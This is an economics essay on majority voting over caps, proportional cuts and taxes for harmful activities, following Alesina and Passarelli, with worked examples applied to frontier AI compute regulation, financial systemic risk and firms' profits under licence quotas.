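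A voter who does less than their type bears a loss, and the loss is convex, meaning that each further unit given up adds more to it than the last. A tiny first cut causes almost no loss. If the loss from a cut *x* is *x*²/2, for example, giving up 0.1 units causes a loss of 0.005 and giving up 0.2 units causes a loss of 0.02, four times as much for twice the cut. Every voter has the same loss function, so a cut of 0.1 units hurts a light user as much as a heavy one.

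The activity also does harm, written ε(*b*) for somebody who does an amount *b*. Everyone suffers the average harm, however much or little they contribute to it. The welfare of voter *i* is therefore:

welfare = −(average of ε(*b*) over all voters) − *c*(*t*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

where *t*ᵢ is the voter's type, *b*ᵢ is what the voter actually does and *c* is the cost function.

In a country of a million voters, someone who cuts their activity by 0.1 units bears the whole loss of 0.005 but lowers average activity by only one ten-millionth of a unit. Alesina and Passarelli assume that each voter is infinitely small, so one person's cut has no effect on the average. Without a policy, everyone therefore stays at their own type, even if they would all be better off if everyone cut back a little.

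Voters choose the level by majority vote, comparing possible levels two at a time. The winning level becomes law, and everyone obeys it. Voters with lower types want stricter limits because they give up less for the same reduction in harm. Each voter's preferences also have a single peak, meaning the voter likes a proposal less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

Under these conditions, the median voter's favourite cap wins. The median voter and everyone with a higher type vote for it over any stricter cap, and the median voter and everyone with a lower type vote for it over any looser one. Each group is a majority, so this cap beats every alternative in a pairwise vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

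The assumption that each voter's preferences have a single peak can fail. When a falling cap reaches a dense cluster of people, it suddenly restricts many more, and tightening it further may become attractive again. Alesina and Passarelli rule this out by assuming that types are spread fairly smoothly. They also consider only taxes with the same rate on every unit, because they cannot guarantee a winner if voters can choose any schedule of rates.

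### What the median voter weighs and what a planner weighs

Call the cap ρ, and let *F*(ρ) be the share of voters whose type is at or below it. The remaining 1 − *F*(ρ) have to cut back. No voter wants a cap above their own type, because lowering it to that point would cost them nothing and would restrain other people. In fact they want it slightly lower still, since their own first small cut is almost free. The median voter's favourite cap satisfies:

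(1 − *F*(ρ)) · ε′(ρ) = *c*′(*t*ₘ − ρ)

The left side is what each voter gains when the cap falls slightly. It multiplies the share of people who must cut back by the harm that each of them stops doing. The right side is the median voter's own cost for the last bit of the cut. A planner would use the same left side but a different right side:

(1 − *F*(ρ)) · ε′(ρ) = average of *c*′(*t* − ρ) over all voters

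Voters below the cap count as zero in this average. Both equations include the full benefit and differ only in whose costs they include.

Propositions 1, 2 and 4 in Alesina and Passarelli follow from this difference. Under Proposition 1, the majority sets the cap tighter than a planner would with the same instrument if, at the level the majority chooses, the median voter's marginal cost is below the population's average, and looser if it is above. Propositions 2 and 4 are the same result for the proportional cut and the tax. For the proportional cut, marginal cost is the cost of cutting one more per cent, and somebody of type 1 then gives up ten times as much as somebody of type 0.1.

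The condition for the tax is simpler in Alesina and Passarelli's 2013 revision. In the 2010 version, the government spent the revenue on a public good, and each further payment hurt the taxpayer more than the last. In the revision, the government returns the revenue to all voters in equal shares, and every dollar is worth the same to everyone. The majority then sets the tax too high exactly when the median type is below the average type. A voter who does less of the activity than average gets back more than they pay, so a higher tax can make them money as well as reduce the harm they suffer.

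Proposition 3 shows that a majority that would set the cap too loose would also set the proportional cut too loose, but the reverse need not hold. The 2013 revision adds that if a majority would set the cap too loose, it cannot set the tax too high. Of the three instruments, the cap is therefore the one a majority is most prone to set too tight. The cap puts the cost on the heaviest users, which raises the average cost while the median voter pays little or nothing. Under a proportional cut or a tax, the median voter has to contribute from the start.

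The danger is greatest when a small minority does most of the activity and the cost of cutting back climbs steeply.

### An example with three groups of users

Suppose 60% of voters are light users with type 0.1, 30% are medium users with type 0.3, and 10% are heavy users with type 1.0. Average use is 0.25, and heavy users account for 40% of it. Each unit of average use harms every voter by 0.02, and a cut of *x* costs *x*²/2, so the marginal cost of a cut is *x*.

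The median voter is a light user. Lowering the cap from 1.0 to 0.1 does not restrict light users, so they want a cap of 0.1 or lower. Below 0.1 the cap restricts everybody, and each further unit of tightening benefits every voter by 0.02. Light users therefore prefer a cap of 0.08, where their own marginal cost, 0.1 − ρ, equals 0.02. A planner would set a much looser cap of 0.98. While the cap restricts only heavy users, each unit that one of them gives up is worth 0.02 to society, so the planner makes each of them cut by 0.02. Proposition 1 also implies that the majority chooses a tighter cap than the planner, because at 0.08 the median voter's marginal cost is 0.02, while the average over all voters is 0.17.

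Under a proportional cut, each further percentage point reduces average use by 0.0025, which saves every voter 0.00005. A light user gives up very little with each point, so the saving exceeds their marginal cost until the cut reaches 50%. The average marginal cost is 13.3 times the light user's, so the planner chooses a cut of 3.8%.

Under a tax, users cut back until their marginal cost of doing so equals the tax rate, or stop altogether if the rate is higher than their type. At rates above 0.3, only the heavy users are left, and each of them uses 1 minus the rate. The light users pay nothing but still receive an equal share of the revenue. Apart from the fixed loss from stopping, their welfare is 0.1 × (rate − 0.02) × (1 − rate), which is highest at a tax of 0.51, halfway between 0.02 and 1. A planner would ignore the revenue, because it only moves money between voters, and would set the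 tax equal to the harm, at 0.02.

| Instrument | Majority's level | Planner's level | Harm avoided at the majority's level | Cost of the cuts at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.08 | 0.98 | 3.4 | 49.7 |
| Proportional cut | 50% | 3.8% | 2.5 | 16.6 |
| Tax, revenue returned equally | 0.51 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 29.5 |

The last two columns are averages per voter, in thousandths, and leave out tax payments because these cancel out. At the level the majority chooses, all three instruments cause much larger losses than gains. The cap is the worst, with losses almost 15 times its gains, and heavy users bear 85% of those losses.

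The example is simpler than the paper's model because it has three groups instead of a smooth spread of types, and this matters most for the tax. Light users' welfare has a second, lower peak at a rate of about 0.25, where medium users still pay the tax, so light users' preferences are not single-peaked. Their preferred rate still wins because they are 60% of the voters and agree on it. The 2013 formula would give a tax of 0.17, but it assumes that nobody stops the activity entirely, and light users stop at 0.1.

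The example also makes harm proportional to use, while in the paper harm grows faster than use. If harm instead rose with the square of each person's use, and total harm before any policy were the same, the planner's cap would fall from 0.98 to 0.93, because the heavy users' last units would now be the most harmful. The majority's cap would be 0.093, so the gap between the two caps would hardly change. Finally, the example assumes that money is worth the same to everybody, as the 2013 revision does. If each further tax payment hurt more than the last, as in the 2010 paper, a high tax would place an extra burden on heavy users that a light-using majority would ignore.

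The size of the harm matters more than any of these. If the harm were 0.10 per unit, five times the earlier figure, the light users would vote for a cap of zero, while a planner would still allow 0.90. Above about 0.28, the planner would also choose zero and the disagreement would disappear. Alesina and Passarelli similarly note that the majority's disregard for other people's costs is most visible when the harm is small relative to the cost of cutting back. Anyone who thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe therefore has little reason to worry that voters will be too strict. They may even worry that voters will be too lenient, because part of the harm would fall on future generations, who have no vote. The paper mentions this problem but leaves it out of the model.

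Proposition 3 also looks less general than its wording suggests. Suppose 40% of voters have type 0, 40% have type 0.5 and 20% have type 1.0, with harm of 0.5 per unit and the same cost function as before. The majority then sets a cap of 0.20, which is looser than the 0.17 a planner would choose. But the majority's proportional cut is 80%, which is tighter than the planner's 67%, a result Proposition 3 rules out. Because the harm is so severe, the cap is low enough that medium users also have to give up a lot, and the cost is less concentrated on heavy users. The comparison between the cap and the tax fails too, because the majority sets a tax of 0.75, which is higher than the planner's 0.50. At rates above 0.50, only heavy users still pay the tax, and the other 80% of voters share in the revenue. The 2013 revision excludes this case by assuming that nobody stops the activity entirely. The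 claim that the cap is the instrument most likely to be too tight is therefore safest when the harm is modest.

### When most voters do the activity

The results reverse when the median voter would have to cut back. Suppose 60% of voters have type 0.5 and the other 40% do none of the activity, with harm of 0.02 per unit again. A majority now sets the cap at 0.488 instead of the planner's 0.48, and the proportional cut at 2.4% instead of 4%. It votes for no tax, although the planner still wants a rate of 0.02. Users would get back only 60 cents of each dollar they paid in tax, because the other 40 cents would go to people who pay nothing.

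Alesina and Passarelli's 2011 version gives driving as the standard example of an activity that voters allow too much of because so many of them enjoy it. As evidence, the 2013 revision cites an estimate that the best petrol tax for the United States would be $1.01 a gallon, more than twice the actual rate. But the same estimate puts Britain's petrol tax above the best level, and driving is common in Britain too, so the number of drivers can't be the whole explanation. Smoking fits the model better, since the rules became very strict as the number of smokers fell. People were also learning more about the harm from smoking, though, which would have led a planner to tighten the rules as well.

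Whether AI is more like driving or like smoking depends on which use of compute the policy restricts. Hardly any voters train frontier AI models, so a cap on training is an extreme version of the voting model's small-minority case and would place no direct burden on the median voter. It could still harm voters indirectly, because chatbots might become worse or more expensive and some voters own shares in the companies. The voting model leaves out these effects, since everyone in it bears only the burden of their own cuts. It also assumes that everyone has a vote, but companies do not.

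Everyday use is harder to classify because it is changing so fast. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February, 51% did not use chatbots at all, 24% used them daily and 4% used them almost constantly. If those answers are right, the median adult's use was zero and the average was higher. The model predicts too high a tax when the median is below the average.

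More people have started using AI since then. *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (SSRS, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use AI every week rose from 52% in February to 65% in May. SSRS and Pew evidently count users differently, since Pew found fewer people using chatbots at all in February than SSRS found using AI weekly. Near-daily use is growing proportionally faster. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August.

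The median American adult is therefore now probably an occasional user. Limits won't necessarily be too lax just because most voters use AI, since the tax result depends on whether the median voter uses more than the average, and the average may be rising just as fast. These surveys count people and days, not compute, and somebody who keeps several AI agents working all day can use far more compute than somebody who asks a chatbot one question each morning. As long as a small group accounts for most of the compute, a tax on everyday AI use looks more like the three-group example than like petrol. If most people came to use similar amounts, voters would be inclined to set the tax too low, as with petrol.

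### Supermajorities and extra votes

Requiring a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the vote, is a common safeguard for minorities, but Alesina and Passarelli explain why it does not solve the problem. The requirement lets heavy users block a limit that is too tight, but it also lets light users block any attempt to loosen one, so the result depends on which policy is already in place. Suppose voters' types are spread smoothly and any change needs two-thirds of the vote. No proposal can then replace an existing level that lies between those preferred by the voters one-third and two-thirds of the way up the distribution. Some of those levels are stricter than the one the median voter wants.

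In the three-group example, suppose there is no cap yet and a new one needs two-thirds of the vote. The light users, with 60%, can't pass their cap of 0.08 alone. They can get the medium users to support a higher cap, but only down to about 0.24, where the medium users would be no better off than with no cap. A cap of 0.24 is still far below the planner's 0.98, because the medium users don't care about the heavy users' costs either. If a cap of 0.08 is already law, the two-thirds rule makes matters worse, because the light users can keep it in place with only a third of the votes.

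Alesina and Passarelli discuss a remedy that keeps simple majority voting but gives extra votes to the people who bear most of the cost. This shifts the decision from the median voter to one with a higher type, whose favourite level is the one a planner would choose. If a share *F* of voters want a tighter cap than the planner does, each of the others needs *F*/(1 − *F*) votes. For example, if the planner's cap is the favourite of the voter three-quarters of the way up the distribution, everyone above that point gets three votes.

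In the example, 90% of voters want a cap tighter than 0.98, so heavy users would tie the vote if they had nine votes each. With slightly more than nine, they would win and set the cap at 0.998, which is a little looser than the planner wants but very close. The right number of votes depends on the instrument. For the proportional cut, giving medium and heavy users slightly more than one and a half votes each would make a medium user the deciding voter. Medium users want a cut of 5.6%, close to the planner's 3.8%.

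Alesina and Passarelli defend extra votes on grounds of efficiency, not fairness, and they admit that the practical problems are "extremely severe". Somebody would have to know how much each person would use without any policy, and people would have a reason to exaggerate that amount or use more before the count. To apply the formula, officials would also have to know the right level of the cap before handing out the votes, in which case they could set the cap themselves.

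## How a majority chooses between a cap and a tax

So far the voters have only set the level of an instrument that someone else chose. If they also choose the instrument, those who do little of the activity have a reason to prefer a cap. In the three-group example, a cap of 0.1 would remove 60% of the activity without restricting the light users, who are the majority, whereas any tax, however small, would cost them money.

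Alesina and Passarelli conclude that a majority may vote for a cap where a planner would choose a tax. The planner prefers the tax because it spreads the cuts over everybody, lets people choose between cutting back and paying, and raises money. In the three-group example, the best tax (0.02) gives society ten times the net gain of the best cap (0.98). They add that when harm rises very steeply with use and revenue has little value, the planner would also choose a cap, though a fairly mild one, because a cap acts directly on the heaviest users.

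Whether the majority really prefers the cap depends mostly on what happens to the tax revenue.

### Comparing the instruments on one scale

A cap produces only cuts, whereas a tax produces cuts and money. To compare them, Alesina and Passarelli add the two together in what they call the revenue equivalent. If a hundred people each cut their activity by 0.2 units, the revenue equivalent is 20, the same as if the government had collected 20 units of tax. Per voter, it comes to:

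- for a cap, the average cut, counting people below the cap as zero
- for a proportional cut, the percentage multiplied by the average type
- for a tax, the average cut plus the tax rate multiplied by the average use that remains

In the three-group example, the revenue equivalent is 0.17 for the majority's favourite cap (0.08), 0.125 for its favourite proportional cut (50%) and 0.226 for its favourite tax (0.51). Of the tax's 0.226, 0.025 is money.

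The 2010 version finds that, for a given revenue equivalent, a proportional cut never causes a voter a smaller loss than a tax does. Suppose that paying *x* in tax and cutting activity by *x* each cause a loss of *x*²/2. A heavy user of type 1 who faces a tax rate of 0.5 does best to cut by 0.2 and pay 0.4 in tax on the remaining 0.8. This contributes 0.6 in total and causes a loss of 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. A 60% proportional cut contributes the same 0.6 but causes a loss of 0.18. The tax hurts less because it splits the contribution between cutting and paying, and the first part of each is almost painless. The same proportions apply to light users, so everybody prefers the tax.

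The argument depends on the first dollar of tax being nearly painless. In their 2013 revision, Alesina and Passarelli value every dollar equally and no longer claim that a majority always chooses the tax. A majority chooses the proportional cut if the median voter is an intermediate user and harm does not rise too steeply with use. They think this happens only in a small set of cases, so they wonder why governments use proportional cuts so often.

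In 2011, Alesina and Passarelli suggested some reasons for choosing a proportional cut over a tax. People see equal percentages as a fair way to share a burden, and a proportional cut involves no payments that politicians could misuse. It also suits bodies with little power to tax, such as the European Union, whose budget they put at 1.4% of its members' income. Countries that wanted to limit AI compute by treaty would probably face the same constraint.

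### Voting on the instrument and the level

With the proportional cut set aside, voters have to choose between a cap and a tax and set its level. If they vote on both at once, the majority may never settle on a policy. Suppose 40% of voters have type 0, 20% have type 0.5 and 40% have type 1.0. Each unit of average use does harm of 0.05, and the government returns all tax revenue in equal shares. The median voter has type 0.5, and their favourite cap is 0.47 and favourite tax is 0.15.

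| Policy | Non-users (40%) | Middle users (20%) | Heavy users (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 0.47 | −0.014 | −0.015 | −0.155 |
| Tax of 0.15 | +0.041 | −0.023 | −0.098 |
| Cap of 0.70 | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.064 |

The tax of 0.15 beats the cap of 0.47 by 80% to 20%, because non-users want the revenue and heavy users want to avoid a deep cut. But the cap of 0.70 beats the tax with the votes of middle and heavy users, and the cap of 0.47 beats the cap of 0.70 with the votes of non-users and middle users. Every other cap also loses to the cap of 0.47, and every other tax loses to the tax of 0.15. No option beats all the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, and the result depends on which vote comes last.

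Voting in two stages solves this problem. Voters first choose the instrument, knowing that the second vote will set the median voter's favourite level. Because there are only two instruments, one must win. In this example the tax wins with 80% of the vote, although the median voter prefers the cap. Alesina and Passarelli point out that under this procedure the median voter always gets their favourite level but may not get their favourite instrument.

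If people vote on both questions at once, a stable result requires more agreement. Alesina and Passarelli look for cases where the median voter prefers the cap and everybody with a lower type does too, since together they form a majority. Their condition for each of these voters is:

1 − *F*(ρ) < average type / own type

Here ρ is the voter's favourite cap, and 1 − *F*(ρ) is the share of people it restricts. If that share is one half, each restricted person has to cut two units to reduce average use by one more unit. Under a tax, people contribute in proportion to their type, so a voter of average type contributes one unit for each unit of revenue equivalent. Someone of slightly lower type finds each unit a little less painful, which saves them twice as much under the cap as under the tax. If the median voter prefers the cap, a voter of slightly lower type must too. The condition always holds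 for voters below the average type, because the right-hand side is then greater than 1.

Proposition 5 in the 2010 version uses this result to predict that the majority will choose the cap, at the median voter's favourite level, if the condition holds, the median type is fairly low, revenue is of little use to voters, and the heaviest users do a lot of harm. A corollary drops the last three requirements. If the median type is below the average and the condition holds for everyone below the median, the majority "always prefers a rule", meaning a cap.

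The corollary is too strong. When the condition holds, lighter users will prefer a cap if the median voter does, but the median voter may not prefer one. In the three-group example, the average type is 2.5 times the median type, so the condition must hold. Yet the light users choose the cap only if they expect to get little of the tax revenue back.

### How much revenue comes back

The table shows a light user's payoff in the three-group example, with each instrument at the level that light users like best.

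| Policy | Light user's payoff |
|---|---|
| No policy | −0.0050 |
| Cap of 0.08 | −0.0018 |
| Proportional cut of 50% | −0.0038 |
| Tax, all revenue returned | +0.0190 |
| Tax, half returned | +0.0065 |
| Tax, a quarter returned | +0.0003 |
| Tax, a tenth returned | −0.0034 |

A tax can raise the payoff above zero because it also takes money from heavy users and gives some of it to light users, whereas a cap can at most remove all the harm. When all the revenue is returned, each voter receives 0.025, five times the harm they would suffer with no policy. All three groups then prefer the majority's tax to the majority's cap. Even heavy users would rather halve their use and pay tax on the rest than cut their use by 92%.

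The cap wins if voters get back less than about one sixth of the revenue. If they get back less than about 9%, even the proportional cut beats the tax. These thresholds depend on how much heavy use there is to tax. If the heavy users had type 0.5 instead of 1.0, the cap would beat the tax whenever voters got back less than 37% of the revenue.

The 2010 version reaches a different conclusion about refunds. Alesina and Passarelli write there that "a very low median prefers the rule in any case", even if the government returns all the revenue in equal payments. The conclusions differ because the three-group example counts a refunded dollar as a full dollar for everybody. In the 2010 version, a refund reduces a voter's net tax bill, and a small bill hurts much less per dollar than a large one. Refunds therefore help people with large bills and do little for people who owe almost nothing, including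 light users who stop the activity and owe no tax.

The tipping point of one sixth can also be read as the value of each refunded dollar to light users. If it were worth less than about 17 cents to them, they would vote for the cap even with a full refund. Alesina and Passarelli acknowledge in the 2011 version that their assumption here departs from the usual one in tax theory. It is hard to defend for cash payments, since someone who owes no tax can still spend a cheque.

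In the 2013 revision, a refunded dollar counts in full, and a majority of light users still chooses the cap. It does so only because Alesina and Passarelli assume that harm rises steeply with use, so the cap's advantage in reducing harm outweighs the refund. In the three-group example, no assumption about how steeply harm rises could make a majority choose the cap while total harm before any policy stays at 0.005, because the refund is much larger than that harm. For the cap to win, the revenue must be small compared with the harm, or most of the revenue must never reach the voters.

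If the government does not return all the revenue, the planner may not prefer the tax either. In the three-group example, if the government wastes more than about 2.7% of the revenue, the planner would choose a small proportional cut over the tax. A majority that rejects a wasteful tax may therefore be right to do so, although its cap of 0.08 is still far too tight. Choosing a cap over a tax is more clearly a mistake if the government spends the money on useful things that voters ignore or do not believe in.

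Alesina and Passarelli note in the 2011 version that governments rarely return environmental tax revenue in equal payments and more often use it to enlarge the budget or reduce other taxes. In a model by Cremer, De Donder and Gahvari (2004), the use of the revenue affects the tax a majority chooses. The majority sets the tax too low if the government uses the revenue to cut taxes on labour and capital in the same proportion. Returning more of it to workers brings the vote closer to the planner's choice.

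### Taxes that start above a threshold

The tax discussed so far has the same rate on every unit, so light users pay it as well as heavy ones. A government could instead exempt light users. Suppose that in the three-group example, anyone who uses more than 0.1 units pays tax on all their use, and everyone else pays nothing. Light users can then use as much as before, medium users cut back to 0.1 units to avoid the tax, and heavy users pay it.

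At a rate of 0.51 with all revenue returned, a light user's payoff is +0.022, higher than under either the cap or the ordinary tax. This tax would beat the cap even if only about 4% of the revenue were returned. A cap's usual advantage for light users is that it costs them little or nothing. A tax that also costs them nothing is more attractive because it brings in money.

Alesina and Passarelli leave taxes with a threshold out of their analysis, because majority voting on both the threshold and the rate might again cycle without settling on a result. They suspect that a majority of light users would choose a tax that rises more steeply with use than the planner's. They also point out that a zero rate up to a limit and a prohibitive rate above it would have the same effect as a cap. But the majority could gain more from a rate that leaves some of the activity in place and raises a lot of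 revenue from it.

In the example, the cap leaves heavy users with 8% of their original use, while the tax with a threshold leaves them with 49%. The majority tolerates more of the harmful activity under the tax because it profits from that activity. If the law already fixes who must pay, voters decide only the rate, and a stable majority is much more likely.

### Voters who train no AI models

Voters who train no frontier models have type zero. Any reduction in training makes them slightly safer at no direct cost, so they would tighten the cap all the way to a ban. A planner might also choose a ban if the danger were great enough, but these voters would choose one even if the danger were small.

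This prediction changes if voters also count their indirect losses as users and shareholders, and the effects on their jobs. Some workers would lose work that depends on AI, while others would keep jobs that AI might have replaced. These voters would want training to continue until the next model did them more harm than good. A voter's type would then have to measure how much they stand to lose when frontier firms train less, which the surveys of chatbot use capture only in part. Voters' beliefs about the danger would also matter more than their own use of compute.

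A broad token tax reaches many more voters. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 45 spend nothing on AI, 45 spend $100 a year and 10 spend $1,000. If nobody changes their spending, a 10% token tax raises $1,450. The median voter spends $100 and pays $10 in tax. If all the revenue is returned in equal shares, this voter gets back $14.50 and gains $4.50. If less than 69% of the revenue is returned, they lose money and will support the tax only if they care enough about reducing AI use.

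A tax on the training runs of the few largest firms could raise the same $1,450 without taxing the median voter directly, so that voter would gain from any of the revenue that was returned. The firms might pass part of the tax on to occasional users through higher prices. But a binding cap on training can also raise prices, and it brings in no revenue if the government gives the licences away. Under the voting model, voters who want some frontier training to continue therefore prefer a tax on the largest firms to a free licence quota, unless they distrust the government with the money, in which case they prefer the quota.

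A tax of this kind would also give voters who received a yearly payment from it a financial interest in frontier training. If they were a majority, they would have a reason to allow a level of training they might otherwise have voted to stop. For people who expect frontier AI to cause a catastrophe, this is an argument against the tax.

A vote for a cap on frontier training is not necessarily a mistake, because Weitzman's analysis can also lead an impartial planner to prefer a cap. Voters and the planner might then choose the same instrument for different reasons. They could still disagree about how strict the cap should be, because voters who own no shares in frontier firms have no reason to count the firms' losses.

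### The application to financial risk

The closest application of the voting model is to banking. In *Financial Systemic Risk* (2013), Masciandaro and Passarelli ask why governments control risky finance mainly through regulation and seldom through taxes. The harm in their model is systemic risk, the danger that one investor's failure spreads to others. An investor's type is the amount of this risk in the portfolio they would choose without any policy.

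In the model, regulation makes investors with risky portfolios cut their risk by a larger percentage than those with safe ones. At one setting, a cautious investor (type 0.2) must cut risk by 10% and a less cautious one (type 0.8) by 40%. A tax would ideally fall on risk itself, but risk is hard to measure, so governments tax transactions instead. Transactions understate the risk of the most dangerous portfolios, so cautious investors pay more tax per unit of risk they create.

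In one example, types are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the median investor is also the average investor. This investor's payoff is −0.23 under regulation and −0.25 under the transaction tax, so the majority chooses regulation and makes it as strict as possible. A planner would choose the tax, which gives an average payoff of −0.26, compared with −0.36 under the best regulation. The majority can therefore prefer regulation even when the median investor is not below the average.

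For mathematical convenience, Masciandaro and Passarelli let portfolios contain negative risk in this calculation. If risk cannot fall below zero, the median investor's best transaction tax gives a payoff of −0.230, compared with −0.229 under regulation. The planner still prefers the tax, but the majority is nearly indifferent.

They also argue that if a majority of cautious investors did choose a tax, it would probably set the rate too low. VoxEU, a website where economists discuss policy, carried the same argument about a European tax on financial transactions. But the formula in the 2013 paper supports it only if transactions are a poor measure of risk. The gap between the majority's tax and the planner's is:

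2 × (average type − median type) × (1 − 2/β)

A higher β means transactions track risk more closely. If the median type is below the average, the majority sets the tax too low when β is below 2 and too high when β is above 2. In another example, where most investors are cautious and the government can tax risk directly, the majority chooses a rate of 7/6, although the best rate is 1.

The same distinction applies to taxes on AI. Tokens and electricity are poor measures of the danger from frontier models, much as transactions are a poor measure of systemic risk. A tax on either would charge ordinary users for harmless activity, so they would have a reason to keep the rate low. A tax on the largest training runs comes closer to taxing the danger, and under the model a majority would be more likely to set that rate too high.

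### How well the theory fits other policies

Alesina and Passarelli give examples that fit their theory. Governments limit pesticides more often than they tax them, and they set emission standards for power stations, steelworks and cement plants. In each case a small group causes the harm. They add that Europe relies more on food rules to reduce obesity, while the United States relies more on taxes. More than 30% of Americans were obese at the time, compared with just over 10% of Europeans.

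These examples are illustrations, and other explanations are possible. For instance, inspecting a few cement plants may be easier than measuring everything they emit. The model leaves out lobbying, which can give a small group of polluters far more influence than their votes would.

Cigarettes fit the theory less well. In the 2011 version, Alesina and Passarelli present low cigarette taxes as evidence for it, citing an estimate that each pack costs American society $10.47. But smokers are a minority, so the theory predicts that the non-smoking majority would set the tax too high. The estimate also includes smokers' own medical costs and lost work, some of which fall on nobody else, so it does not establish that the tax is too low. Governments also both tax cigarettes and restrict smoking, whereas voters in the model have to choose a single instrument.

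The voters in the model can also be countries. When economists applied it to the members of the European Union, the outcome depended on how the countries were distributed. A vote among governments on AI could depend on this just as much, because a country with frontier firms would consider losses that other countries could ignore.

The assumption that people vote according to what a policy costs them has better evidence. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues, in *The Political Consequences of Green Policies*, studied Milan's ban on polluting cars. Owners of the banned cars lost a median of €3,750 and became significantly more likely to vote for Lega, a right-wing populist party that opposed the ban. This fits the model's account of people restricted by a limit. The study does not show whether everyone else supported the ban because it cost them nothing, or whether they would have preferred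 a tax on the same cars.

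## What each instrument does to the few firms that build frontier models

Frontier firms count their own losses carefully, even if voters do not. A quota with free licences can leave these firms richer than no policy would, while a tax almost always leaves them poorer, even when it cuts compute by the same amount.

### Who uses the compute and who owns it

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute used by five top frontier developers, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. At the end of 2025, the estimates ranged from about 1.7 million at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide.

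Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Of the five developers, only Google and Meta are among these owners. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, owns large data centres but has begun renting some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

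The developers' share of compute may grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

### How a limit can raise profits

In the earlier example, a firm that bought blocks of compute was still worse off with a free licence than with no policy, because each block was worth a fixed amount to it. A limit on a whole industry, by contrast, leaves customers with less to buy, so the price goes up.

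Suppose four identical frontier firms sell AI services, and each unit of service takes one unit of compute. Customers buy *Q* units in total when the price is *P* = 10 − *Q*, and each unit costs a firm 4 to supply (all money is in billions of dollars). Selling an extra unit brings a firm the market price but slightly lowers the price of the *q* units it already sells, so the firm expands until its extra revenue, *P* − *q*, falls to the unit cost of 4. Each firm sells a quarter of the total, so 10 − *Q* − *Q*/4 = 4 and *Q* = 4.8. The price is then 5.2, and the firms' combined profit is 5.76.

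Now the government issues free licences for 3 units in total. The price rises to 7, the firms earn 3 on every unit, and their combined profit rises to 9.

A tax of *t* per unit changes the condition to 10 − *Q* − *Q*/4 = 4 + *t*, so a government that wants *Q* = 3 needs a tax of 2.25. Customers again pay 7, but the firms keep only 0.75 per unit.

| Policy | Units sold | Price | Firms' profit | Government revenue |
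|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.76 | 0 |
| Free licences for 3 units | 3 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Auctioned licences for 3 units | 3 | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| Tax of 2.25 per unit | 3 | 7 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

Customers buy the same amount at the same price under all three policies, so their gain from the service, beyond what they pay for it, falls from 11.52 to 4.50 in each case. They have a reason to care which policy the government picks only if some of the revenue comes back to them.

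The firms' combined profit under a free quota is *Q* × (6 − *Q*), which is more than 5.76 for any quota between 1.2 and 4.8, so they gain from any cut of less than 75%. A quota of 1 would leave them with 5, and a moratorium with nothing. For *n* equal firms facing this kind of demand, a free quota raises profits if it cuts sales by less than (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two firms gain from cuts of less than half. A monopolist never gains, because it already sells the most profitable amount.

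James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the original argument in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response* (1975), about industries with many small competitors. Competition already leaves such firms with no extra profit, so a free quota that also keeps newcomers out can only help them, while a tax causes losses until enough firms have closed. Buchanan and Tullock wanted to explain why governments so often choose direct limits when most economists prefer taxes. As the economist Gary Yohe summarises it, their answer was that regulated firms prefer limits and have the means to press for them.

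Yohe comments that economists' preference for taxes was never entirely well founded, given work such as Weitzman's on uncertainty. A government may therefore choose a limit for good reasons, so the fact that limits are common does not prove that firms got their way. In a comment also titled *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, Main and Baird (1976) found a mistake in another part of the article, about two consumers who bother each other, but it does not affect the argument about firms.

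The claim that a tax can't raise profits fails when customers hardly react to the price. If a 1% price rise cut sales by only 0.5%, four firms with a unit cost of 4 would charge 8. A tax of 1 would then raise the price to 10 and their profits by about 12%. This exception probably doesn't apply to frontier AI, because customers can switch to cheaper models slightly behind the frontier.

Those cheaper models also limit what firms can gain from a quota. Suppose suppliers outside the policy, such as foreign firms or hosts of freely downloadable models, can serve customers for 6 per unit. They sell nothing while the price is 5.2, but under the free quota they keep the price from rising above 6, so the licensed firms earn 6 in total instead of 9. If outside suppliers could serve customers for less than 5.92, the licensed firms would be better off with no quota.

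In this situation, the tax would hurt the regulated firms much more than the licence quota would. It raises their cost to 6.25, so outsiders at 6 would take all their customers and the government would collect nothing. Licensed firms would at least keep their 3 units. Bornstein and Bedi want allowances to be free partly because they expect AI companies to move abroad if they have to pay for them.

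### Giving licences away, selling them and letting firms trade

In an auction, firms would bid up to 3 for each licence, because a unit that costs 4 to supply sells for 7. The government then collects the whole scarcity rent of 9. If only four firms bid, they might keep bids low, but the government could let anyone bid, including cloud companies and start-ups.

A government could protect the firms from losses by giving away only 64% of the licences and auctioning the rest. The firms would then earn 5.76, the same as before, and the treasury would receive 3.24. The government could also give all the licences away and later recover part of the rent through a tax on unusually high profits. Faivre and Cen think such a tax may suit AI firms that profit from scarce inputs.

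The most ambitious auction proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, governments cap the total production of compute and robots, sell permits to the highest bidder, let companies trade them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a basic income. It adds that permits are harder to evade than a tax because companies pay before they build, and that a small group would still own the machines.

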